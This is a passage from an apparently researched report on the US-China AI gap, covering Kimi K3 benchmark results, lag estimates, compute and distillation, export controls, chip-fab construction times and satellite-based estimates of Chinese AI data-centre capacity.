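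Estimates of the gap disagreed most over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's votes on web-page coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking or handling very long documents. K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

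British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI then asked K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

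K3 was therefore close to the best American models at some useful everyday work, particularly building web pages, but far behind them on some of the hardest tasks.

### How the lag has changed since 2023

The gap has shrunk a lot since 2023, but not steadily. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, gives approximate readings from Epoch AI's index. The best American model was about 26 points ahead in September 2023 and only 3 points ahead in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lead grew to about 9 points by November 2025. On release, K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5.

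Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 9-point gap equals nearly eight months and a 5-point gap a little over four. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw a similar decline for open-weight models, estimating their lag at six to ten months in early 2025 and later at four to seven months.

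A lag in months can be misleading when the leaders speed up. So far, this section has measured lag by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Lag can also be measured by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower is 7 points behind and gains 14 points a year, while the leader gains 28. The leader passed the follower's present level three months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's.

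METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably because AI now does much of the research. This acceleration would help explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro is 18 points behind on the Intelligence Index but only three months behind on the Progress Index. Looking back, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected users in April 2026.

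Public comparisons also miss unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before anyone outside the company had it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned in January that the real gap might be growing because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

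By November, several forecasts pointed to a wider gap. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that DeepSeek's researchers, in internal discussions in October, put the gap at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if Chinese developers could no longer train on the outputs of American models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published two days earlier, also gives a figure of up to nine months. CNBC reported that the gap could widen through 2027, and the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that it "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

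A nine-month gap would still be within the range seen since 2023. The forecast is also conditional, and the forecasters have not publicly explained their reasoning.

### Why ten times the compute buys only months

The compute lag assumes that a given level of ability always takes the same amount of compute. In fact developers find better methods every year, so the amount falls. If it falls by a factor a each year, and the follower has the same methods as the leader, the lag in ability is

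**lag in years = ln R / ln (g × a)**

where R is the compute ratio and g is the yearly growth in compute, as before. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year. With R = 10 and g = 3.3, the lag drops from 1.9 years to one year. If one also counts the servers that Chinese companies rent abroad, R was at most 6 at the end of 2025, and the lag is about nine months. The threefold rate is only an assumption here, but any fast improvement in methods has a similar effect.

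Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show how large the improvement has been. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train and scored 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek's R1 took a fifth as many and scored 139 less than two years later, partly because it reasons at length before answering, which uses more compute per reply. In November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with about a sixteenth of the training compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, which scored 150. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 120 times as much training compute as K2 Thinking and scored 147. The American figures are speculative, but differences in compute this large clearly do not produce similar differences in ability.

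Chinese developers can use the same methods because much of the research is public. Scientists publish papers, engineers change employers, and open weights let anyone examine and adapt a finished model. When DeepSeek publishes a cheaper training method, Moonshot and Z.ai can use it within months, and so can OpenAI. American companies also build directly on Chinese models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). Open research keeps the lag short, but it also makes it hard for China to keep an advantage in efficiency. Qi notes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete with Chinese ones on cost as well as ability.

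A follower also uses less compute on experiments and failed attempts. By the time a Chinese company starts, it knows that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to reach it.

### DeepSeek's training cost and its chips

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a Chinese company getting strong results from few resources. In its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, it put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which would take about 57 days to complete the run. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

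The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, according to the V3 report, and leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Commentators nevertheless often compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. V3's training was efficient, but not extraordinarily so. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.4 × 10^24 calculations, which means each H800 did about 340 trillion useful calculations a second, or 17% of its rated 8-bit speed.

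One can use that rate to see how much of China's compute a leading model takes. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 needed about 2.4 × 10^25 calculations. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. At DeepSeek's rate:

**2.4 × 10^25 ÷ 340 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 27,000 chips for a month**

Those 27,000 chips are less than 1% of the 3 million H100e that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. Even if the final run is only a fifth of the programme, as Cunningham suggests, a company could finish the rest with the same chips in another four months. China therefore has enough compute to train a few very good models. But a tenfold shortage limits how many companies can try to train one, how many ideas each can test, and how many people can use the resulting models.

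Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American developers had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones and were putting huge amounts of it into research on the next generation. Lin said that in China, meeting daily demand already used "the vast majority of our compute". Successful models make the research shortage worse, because serving each new user leaves fewer chips for research.

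DeepSeek eases the problem by running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, so it can keep its Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4. Demand from its business customers was perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. DeepSeek is also planning its own data centre.

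DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. A company has reasons to blame its equipment, but this explanation fits CAISI's finding that V4 does worst on tests DeepSeek could not prepare it for, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips.

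V4 is moderately cheap to run. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability, and found that V4 cost less on five of seven tests. Across the tests, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Distillation and its curbs

Chinese models get some of their abilities from American ones through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For AI agents, the most valuable material is the record of an entire task, such as how the stronger model read a program, found the fault, ran tests and corrected its mistakes. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

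Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP lists more than 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The companies have not confirmed these findings in full. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

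The amount of text is small for AI training. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, 44.8 million exchanges would total about 450 billion tokens, just over 1% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used for LongCat. But developers use such material late in training, when a model learns how to reason and act and the quality of the text matters much more than the quantity.

Distillation could also explain why the lag stayed short while American models kept improving. Chinese developers could train on the outputs of each new, better American model, so progress in the United States also improved Chinese models.

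OpenAI and Anthropic began to police the practice much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Chinese researchers cited in *The Information*, their newest models put a statistical fingerprint in the text they write and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The fingerprint helps prove copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it. A developer can also spread its requests over many ordinary-looking accounts to avoid the weaker answers.

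It is hard to tell how much distillation has contributed. The DeepSeek researchers expected the gap to grow by three to six months without it, which implies that distillation is worth that much. This is the most direct estimate available, from people who should know, but it is an informal guess that reached the public second-hand. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that distillation clearly contributed to K3's success but was far from the only cause, and notes that K3's score was exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models.

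Differences between the Chinese companies also suggest that copying from American models is not decisive. Moonshot overtook Alibaba in July, though it had allegedly made only about an eighth as many exchanges with those models. The Decoder argues that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's K3 support the allegations against the company. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate attacks, leaving less to copy. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and only about four months behind at hacking.

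tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop. If they are right, the present lag understates the effect of a compute shortage, because Chinese companies have been making up for missing chips with American outputs.

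### Controls, money and talent

China would probably be behind even if it could buy any chip it wanted, because its AI start-ups have far less money than their American rivals. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. Moonshot's latest funding round raised $3.5 billion, which was large for a Chinese start-up, but Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

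Large Chinese internet companies have more to spend. Sellers applied to export 3.4 million H200-class chips to China, which would cost roughly $85 billion to $120 billion at the prices Nvidia probably charged. Not every application reflects a firm order, but companies mainly short of money would not have bid up the price of H200 servers threefold in a year. Beijing's import limits caused part of the chip shortage.

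The controls also reduce Chinese companies' revenue. A company without enough chips has to turn users away or give them a slower model, so it earns less and investors value it less. Comparing only those Chinese and American companies that have equal revenue would therefore miss some of the damage the controls do.

Talent is a less convincing explanation, because China has many excellent AI researchers and publishes more than any other country. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks Chinese teams lack a willingness to take risks. He described them as experts at getting the most out of very few chips, but less ready to define a new direction. Limited compute may contribute to this too, since a company that has enough compute for only one large training run will prefer a method that is known to work.

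Companies with unrestricted access to chips can also fall behind. Amazon is among the world's largest owners of AI chips, but Raschka finds that its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders in December 2026, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Medium 3, a model from the French company Mistral, which has never faced these controls, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, four points below DeepSeek's R1 score from January.

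The formula for the lag gives a rough estimate of the controls' possible effect. If all 3.4 million chips had arrived, they would have slightly more than doubled Chinese companies' compute. Dividing R by 2.1, with the same assumptions about growth and methods as before, shortens the lag by about four months. That may be too high, because the formula predicts a longer lag than the tests show and the applications probably exceeded real demand, or too low, because without controls Chinese companies would have bought Blackwell chips and had them years earlier. An effect of a few months is plausible, but this estimate is calculated from assumptions rather than measured.

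### What evidence would show the effect of the controls

The history of the gap does not show how much the controls explain. The gap was widest in 2023, when China could still buy the H800, and narrowed as the rules became stricter. This does not mean the controls helped China, because Chinese companies were starting late after the release of ChatGPT, they kept using chips they had bought earlier, and smuggling and rentals of chips abroad grew.

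A sudden change in supply is more informative, because one can compare Chinese models before and after it. The April 2025 ban on the H20 looks like a good case, since sales never recovered. If the chips mattered, Chinese progress should have slowed some months later.

In Epoch AI's data, the gap between the best American and Chinese scores grew from about 2 points in July 2025 to about 9 in November. The best American score rose from 147 to 154 over those months. The best Chinese score had risen from 139 in January to 145 in July, but it hardly moved for the rest of the year, even though Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released new models.

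However, this is weak evidence that the ban had an effect. The H20 is poor at training, so losing it should have made it harder to run models before it made it harder to train them. The supply of smuggled chips, which are much better for training, tripled in 2025. Each score is uncertain by around 3 points in either direction, and the comparison relies on only a handful of releases. The gap then narrowed again in the first half of 2026, even though H20 sales were still close to zero.

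Comparing Chinese companies avoids some of these problems, since they all face the same American competition. DeepSeek, which tried to move its training to Huawei's chips, led China at the start of 2025 but has since lost that position to Moonshot. *The Information* reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and that these chips were vital to training K3. This suggests that access to Nvidia's chips matters for the best models, though the two companies also differ in funding, model size and how much they allegedly distilled.

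The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide a better test. It should hurt Moonshot more than companies with many chips inside China. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If its models fall behind those of its Chinese rivals in the second half of 2027, the loss of compute would be a likely cause.

But the American crackdown on distillation began only two months before the rule, and Moonshot may depend on distillation too. Comparing Moonshot with Alibaba could help separate the two effects. Alibaba allegedly distilled far more and has more chips of its own, so a decline at Alibaba would suggest that the distillation curbs were responsible, while a decline at Moonshot alone would suggest that the chip rule was.

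## Chip factories in the United States, Taiwan and China: how long they take to build

The export controls would matter much less if China could make enough advanced chips itself. China builds chip factories, known as fabs, considerably faster than the United States does, but only about as fast as Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's chips are made. A fab also produces nothing until engineers have installed its tools and got them working.

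### Averages since 1990

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China took 701 days, and the Americas, where most of the fabs are in the United States, took 736.

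Those averages hide a large change over time:

| Country | Average days, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 1990–2000 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 918 | 55 | 22 |
| China | 675 | 14 | 95 |
| Taiwan | 642 | 27 | 27 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose by 38% from 665 days in the 1990s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s. By the last decade of the study, a fab took eight months longer to build in the United States than in China, while China and Taiwan differed by only about a month.

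VerWey measures build time from the start of construction, so the figures leave out earlier work on design and permits. The sample also leaves out expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often use to add capacity, and it mixes simple fabs with advanced ones.

Among the largest fabs, those that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, fabs in China were the fastest in the world to build, at 655 days. But most of China's large advanced fabs belonged to foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The study also ends before the equipment controls of October 2022. Its figures therefore show how fast a fab could open in China when its owner could buy the tools it wanted, which SMIC no longer can.

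More recent figures come from Exyte, a German company that builds fabs. According to Semiconductor Digest, an Exyte manager said that a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months, while American fabs take 38 months and European ones 34. Exyte counts from permitting and design to the first wafers, so its figures are not comparable with VerWey's. The Taiwanese figure is also a single example. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte attributes the American delay to the time it takes to get permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction.

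### TSMC in Arizona and Tainan

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, planning to spend $12 billion and start production in 2024, according to Xataka On. It bought 1,129 acres of desert in Phoenix that December and began building four months later. The site now has one working fab and several more at different stages:

| Stage | First fab | Second fab | Third fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began | April 2021 | February 2022 | April 2025 |
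| Building finished | Mid-2022 | April 2025 | Under construction |
| First tools moved in | December 2022 | Planned for late 2026 | Planned for September 2027 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Planned for second half of 2027 | Planned by end of decade |

The first fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production, a year longer than VerWey's American average. The building went up in little more than a year. Installing the tools and getting them to produce usable chips took two years. A large fab may have 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections to supplies such as gas, water and electricity. Once the tools are in, qualifying the production lines and increasing output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

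In July 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a fab (Fortune, 2023). It sent hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan to help (AnandTech, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). Until December 2023, TSMC was also in a dispute with local unions over safety, training and the use of foreign workers (APH Networks, *TSMC delays second Arizona chip foundry*).

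Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, thought the problem was general. He said only a few places had developed these skills over the past decades, "predominantly in Taiwan and in Korea and a bit in China" (EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*).

The postponement proved largely unnecessary. TSMC began volume production in late 2024, about when it originally planned, and the City of Phoenix says the fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan.

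The best Taiwanese comparison is Fab 18 in Tainan, because TSMC is copying its design in Arizona as closely as local rules and the site allow. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in January 2018 and reached volume production in the first half of 2020, a little over two years later. The similar factory in Arizona took more than a year longer. Some of the extra time was probably due to starting in a new country during a pandemic, so later Arizona fabs could take less time.

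The second fab has not gone faster so far. TSMC planned to start production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022), later postponed this to 2028, and then moved it forward to the second half of 2027. According to the Arizona Technology Council, the building was complete in April 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to move in the tools only in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year and a half later.

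TSMC can buy any tool on the market, so an empty building is not by itself evidence of export controls. The schedule seems to have been partly a business decision. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the earlier date to strong demand from American customers, who had urged the company to hurry.

TSMC is also adding a fab in Tainan for the same 3-nanometre generation of chips. It told investors on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that volume production there would begin in the first half of 2027, earlier than at the second Arizona fab. TSMC gave no groundbreaking date, so we can learn little about construction speed from this comparison, but on this schedule American companies will get additional chips from Tainan before they get them from Arizona.

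The slow pace in Arizona has mattered little to the AI gap so far, because American companies buy their chips from Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years. The Arizona plants will make them less dependent on Taiwan, but slowly. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab there on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, and began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). AI chips need advanced packaging as well as logic dies, so a new Arizona fab alone does not give the United States a complete domestic supply.

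### Permits and the CHIPS Act

TSMC's Arizona site needs more than 600 permits, covering matters from building structure to hazardous chemicals, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024). Phoenix rezoned the land and issued the wastewater permit, and Maricopa County issued the air permit. State and local governments grant most American environmental permits, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* puts the federal Environmental Protection Agency's share at less than 5%.

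Permits can still be slow. A 2017 White House report that VerWey cites found that air permits took 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Permits can also delay changes at a running fab, where chipmakers keep updating their tools and processes. Intel avoided these delays at its Aloha, Oregon fab with a flexible permit that approved changes in advance as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. Intel made 150 to 200 changes under the permit and saved hundreds of working days.

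There is little sign that permits caused the main delays in Arizona. TSMC started building the first fab 11 months after announcing it, and also had to buy the land in that time. It started the third within hours of receiving a permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. TSMC may have been waiting for that permit, but in 2024 it had not expected to start until 2026.

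Federal subsidies brought another review. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major federal action" before going ahead, and paying for part of a fab could count as one. A company building on private land with only its own money might not need this review.

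The environmental review started once the Commerce Department and a company had agreed on preliminary terms for a grant. Officials wrote an environmental assessment, and if they found no significant effects, the review ended there, as NIST explains. Otherwise they had to prepare a full environmental impact statement, and the government could not pay out the money until the review was over. VerWey warned in 2021 that this could badly delay new fabs, because federal reviews with a full statement had averaged 4.5 years.

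TSMC avoided most of the risk by asking for federal money only to buy and install equipment. It paid for the buildings itself, so it could start on them without waiting for the review. It agreed on terms for up to $6.6 billion in April 2024, when the first fab was nearly complete. Seven weeks later, officials published a draft assessment that found no significant environmental effects as long as TSMC took certain precautions. A company that needed the grant to pay for its buildings would have had to wait for the review before starting construction.

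Congress removed much of this problem in October 2024 with the Building Chips in America Act. NIST explains that the law exempts funding decisions for some chip projects from the definition of a major federal action. The exemption covers projects that began by the end of 2024, receive only federal loans or loan guarantees, or get grants worth no more than a tenth of their cost. Projects still need air, water and building permits. The law came too late to affect the construction of TSMC's first two fabs, and it does not address the shortage of people who can install tools.

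### Chinese fabs and their tools

Fast construction helps only with the building, which is a small part of a fab's cost. SMIC spends 80 to 83% of its investment in older production lines on tools, according to *SMIC (Trans): Street Too Bearish on Smartphones* (2026), Dolphin Research's transcript of the company's February earnings call. China can put up the building very quickly, but export controls restrict which tools SMIC can install in it.

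SMIC has had trouble getting tools for several years. In February 2023 it told investors that production at its new Beijing plant would start one or two quarters late because suppliers had not delivered essential equipment on time.

By 2026, SMIC had bought key tools in advance but did not yet have all the supporting equipment. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the tools might therefore not form complete production lines that year, according to *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, a transcript from 業績會第一現場. SMIC expected to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026, compared with 50,000 added in 2025, while spending roughly the same $8 billion.

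Zhao blamed "external factors" and did not name the American controls. But SMIC also said that geopolitics had made deliveries unpredictable and that approvals were beyond its control, which sounds very much like export licensing. Another cause was a boom in memory factories, which had lengthened the wait for equipment everywhere. By contrast, TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, and it raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

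SMIC has enough customers. Its fabs ran at 95.7% of capacity at the end of 2025, and its profit in the second quarter of 2026 was 262% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Zhao attributed the growth to demand for chips that support AI processors, such as power-management chips. Much of SMIC's new capacity is for older kinds of chips like these, so one can't tell from the 40,000 wafers how many Ascend chips SMIC could make for Huawei.

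Even a fully equipped fab may produce few working chips. SMIC's yield is about half of TSMC's, so it needs nearly twice as much tool capacity to make the same number of working chips, and it has trouble buying tools. Dolphin Research thinks low yields on SMIC's most advanced chips are also reducing its profits, though SMIC points to the cost of its new equipment.

New tools can also lower yields temporarily. In May 2025 Zhao said that an accident during maintenance and problems with newly installed equipment had made SMIC's yields fluctuate, and that the effects would last another four to five months (GMT8 Press, *SMIC International*, 2025). Zhao did not say who had made the equipment, and TSMC also needs time to adjust new tools, so this is weak evidence about the controls' effect.

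Chinese toolmakers could eventually supply the equipment for China's fab shells. In May 2026 SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and Gerald Yin, who heads the toolmaker AMEC, appeared together on state television to ask Chinese fabs to try more domestic tools on working production lines. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* cites industry figures who think the next three to five years will determine whether these tools are reliable and fast enough for mass production. Fabs are reluctant to test them because a bad tool can ruin wafers that customers are waiting for. If the tools become good enough, China's construction speed will give it a much larger advantage than it does now.

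For the next year or two, memory is the more urgent problem, since Huawei is short of HBM rather than logic dies. Zhao said in February that HBM production is limited mainly by the steps after the wafers leave the fab, when the manufacturer thins them, stacks the dies and tests the stacks. These steps are slow to expand, and customers take a long time to approve the product. CXMT could therefore open a new fab quickly and still wait a long time before it had much more HBM to sell to Huawei.

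## Horinger and Ulanqab: how fast China builds AI data centres

Data centres are much simpler buildings than chip factories. Chinese companies have put some of their largest data centres in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cool weather and cheap wind and solar power. Huawei's campus at Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, had its first AI building running 20 months after crews began clearing the land. By August 2026 the campus had three AI buildings, with 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

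### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei broke ground on 8 October 2023. According to China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023), a report in a state-owned newspaper, the site covers 398 hectares and will have room for more than a million servers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to work out when each AI building started running:

| Date | AI buildings running | IT power | H100e |
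|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Some buildings started up much sooner than others after their shells were finished. Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025 and running by June. Building 4 was almost complete in the same month, lacking only some cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not count it as running until May 2026. On average, a building at Horinger has taken about two years from the start of shell construction to roughly full operation.

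Epoch AI's forecast of February 2028 is for Building 6, the only new AI building under construction in August 2026. Huawei had not yet started on Building 3. Epoch AI based the forecast on the average of the two years that construction took at Horinger and the 550 days that a similar Huawei building took in the eastern city of Wuhu.

### How cooling equipment reveals power

A satellite can't see the chips, but it can see the equipment that removes their heat. The cooling units usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where an analyst can count them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

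**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

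The method is not always so accurate. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. The model once gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

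Air-quality permits in the United States often provide a second estimate, because they list a site's backup generators. For Horinger, Epoch AI lists satellite images, company disclosures and its own estimates of chip supply as evidence, but no such permit.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so they thought it unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The four finished buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

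They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured ghost images around several fans, which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Such signs show that a building is working, but not how many of its racks are full.

### From 170 megawatts to 81,000 H100e

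To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the share of racks reported to be occupied in the Horinger New Area. It therefore expects 216 MW from four buildings that could support 286 MW. But the 76% covers the whole area, where many other companies have data centres. If Huawei's own racks were full, the three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

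Epoch AI also has to infer which chips are in the racks. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei installed the chips it was selling four months before each building started running. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and the 910Bs add a little, so the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of this range is almost four times the bottom. Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received roughly a ninth of them. That is plausible for the company's flagship site, but the site could also have received half as many.

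Horinger's 170 MW of IT power works out to about 2.1 kilowatts for each of its 81,000 H100e, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 18 times Horinger's compute. Epoch AI calculated Horinger's chip count from its power, so the 2.1 kilowatts mainly reflects the rated power of Huawei's chips and an allowance for the rest of the server, and is not a measurement.

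The next building will need even more power for the same compute. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fill it with Ascend 950DTs. In the table's forecasts, the building adds 135 MW and 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The 950DT has faster memory than the 910C but only about two-thirds of its processing power.

### Wuhu and VNET's campus in Ulanqab

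Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs, examined the leading candidates closely, and found only two sites that seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus in Wuhu, where the company launched its AI cluster in April 2025, according to Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025). The Wuhu building that Epoch AI used in its forecast took about 18 months to build, six months less than the Horinger average.

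The other is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. It belongs to VNET, a company that builds and leases out data centres. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests that ByteDance may own and use the chips there, but calls this speculative.

Crews began clearing VNET's site in March 2024. The first building was running 15 months later, in July 2025, and by December four buildings had 221 MW of IT power and about 123,000 H100e. VNET reached more power in 20 months than Huawei did at Horinger in 34.

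VNET has been slower with its next four buildings. Epoch AI says the first five took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, though its dates give 15 months for the first and at least 19 for the second. Crews cleared the land for the next four in late 2024, and none was structurally complete by mid-2026. Epoch AI expects these four to take about two years, and the nine-building section to reach 700 MW in late 2027 or early 2028.

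Epoch AI estimated the start-up dates in Ulanqab by assuming that VNET's customers needed three months to install their servers after each building was complete. VNET's own figures suggest that this is optimistic. According to Pulse 2.0's *VNET*, customers were using 744 MW of the company's wholesale capacity in June 2026, up from 511 MW a year earlier. The 221 MW in Ulanqab all started up within that year, so if customers were using all of it, it would account for nearly all of the 233 MW increase. VNET was filling other campuses too, so the halls in Ulanqab were probably not yet full.

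Xinhua, the state news agency, reports an earlier start in *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), with the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab cluster operating since October 2024. But in February 2025 none of the five buildings that Epoch AI was watching had a finished roof, so the two sources are probably describing different buildings.

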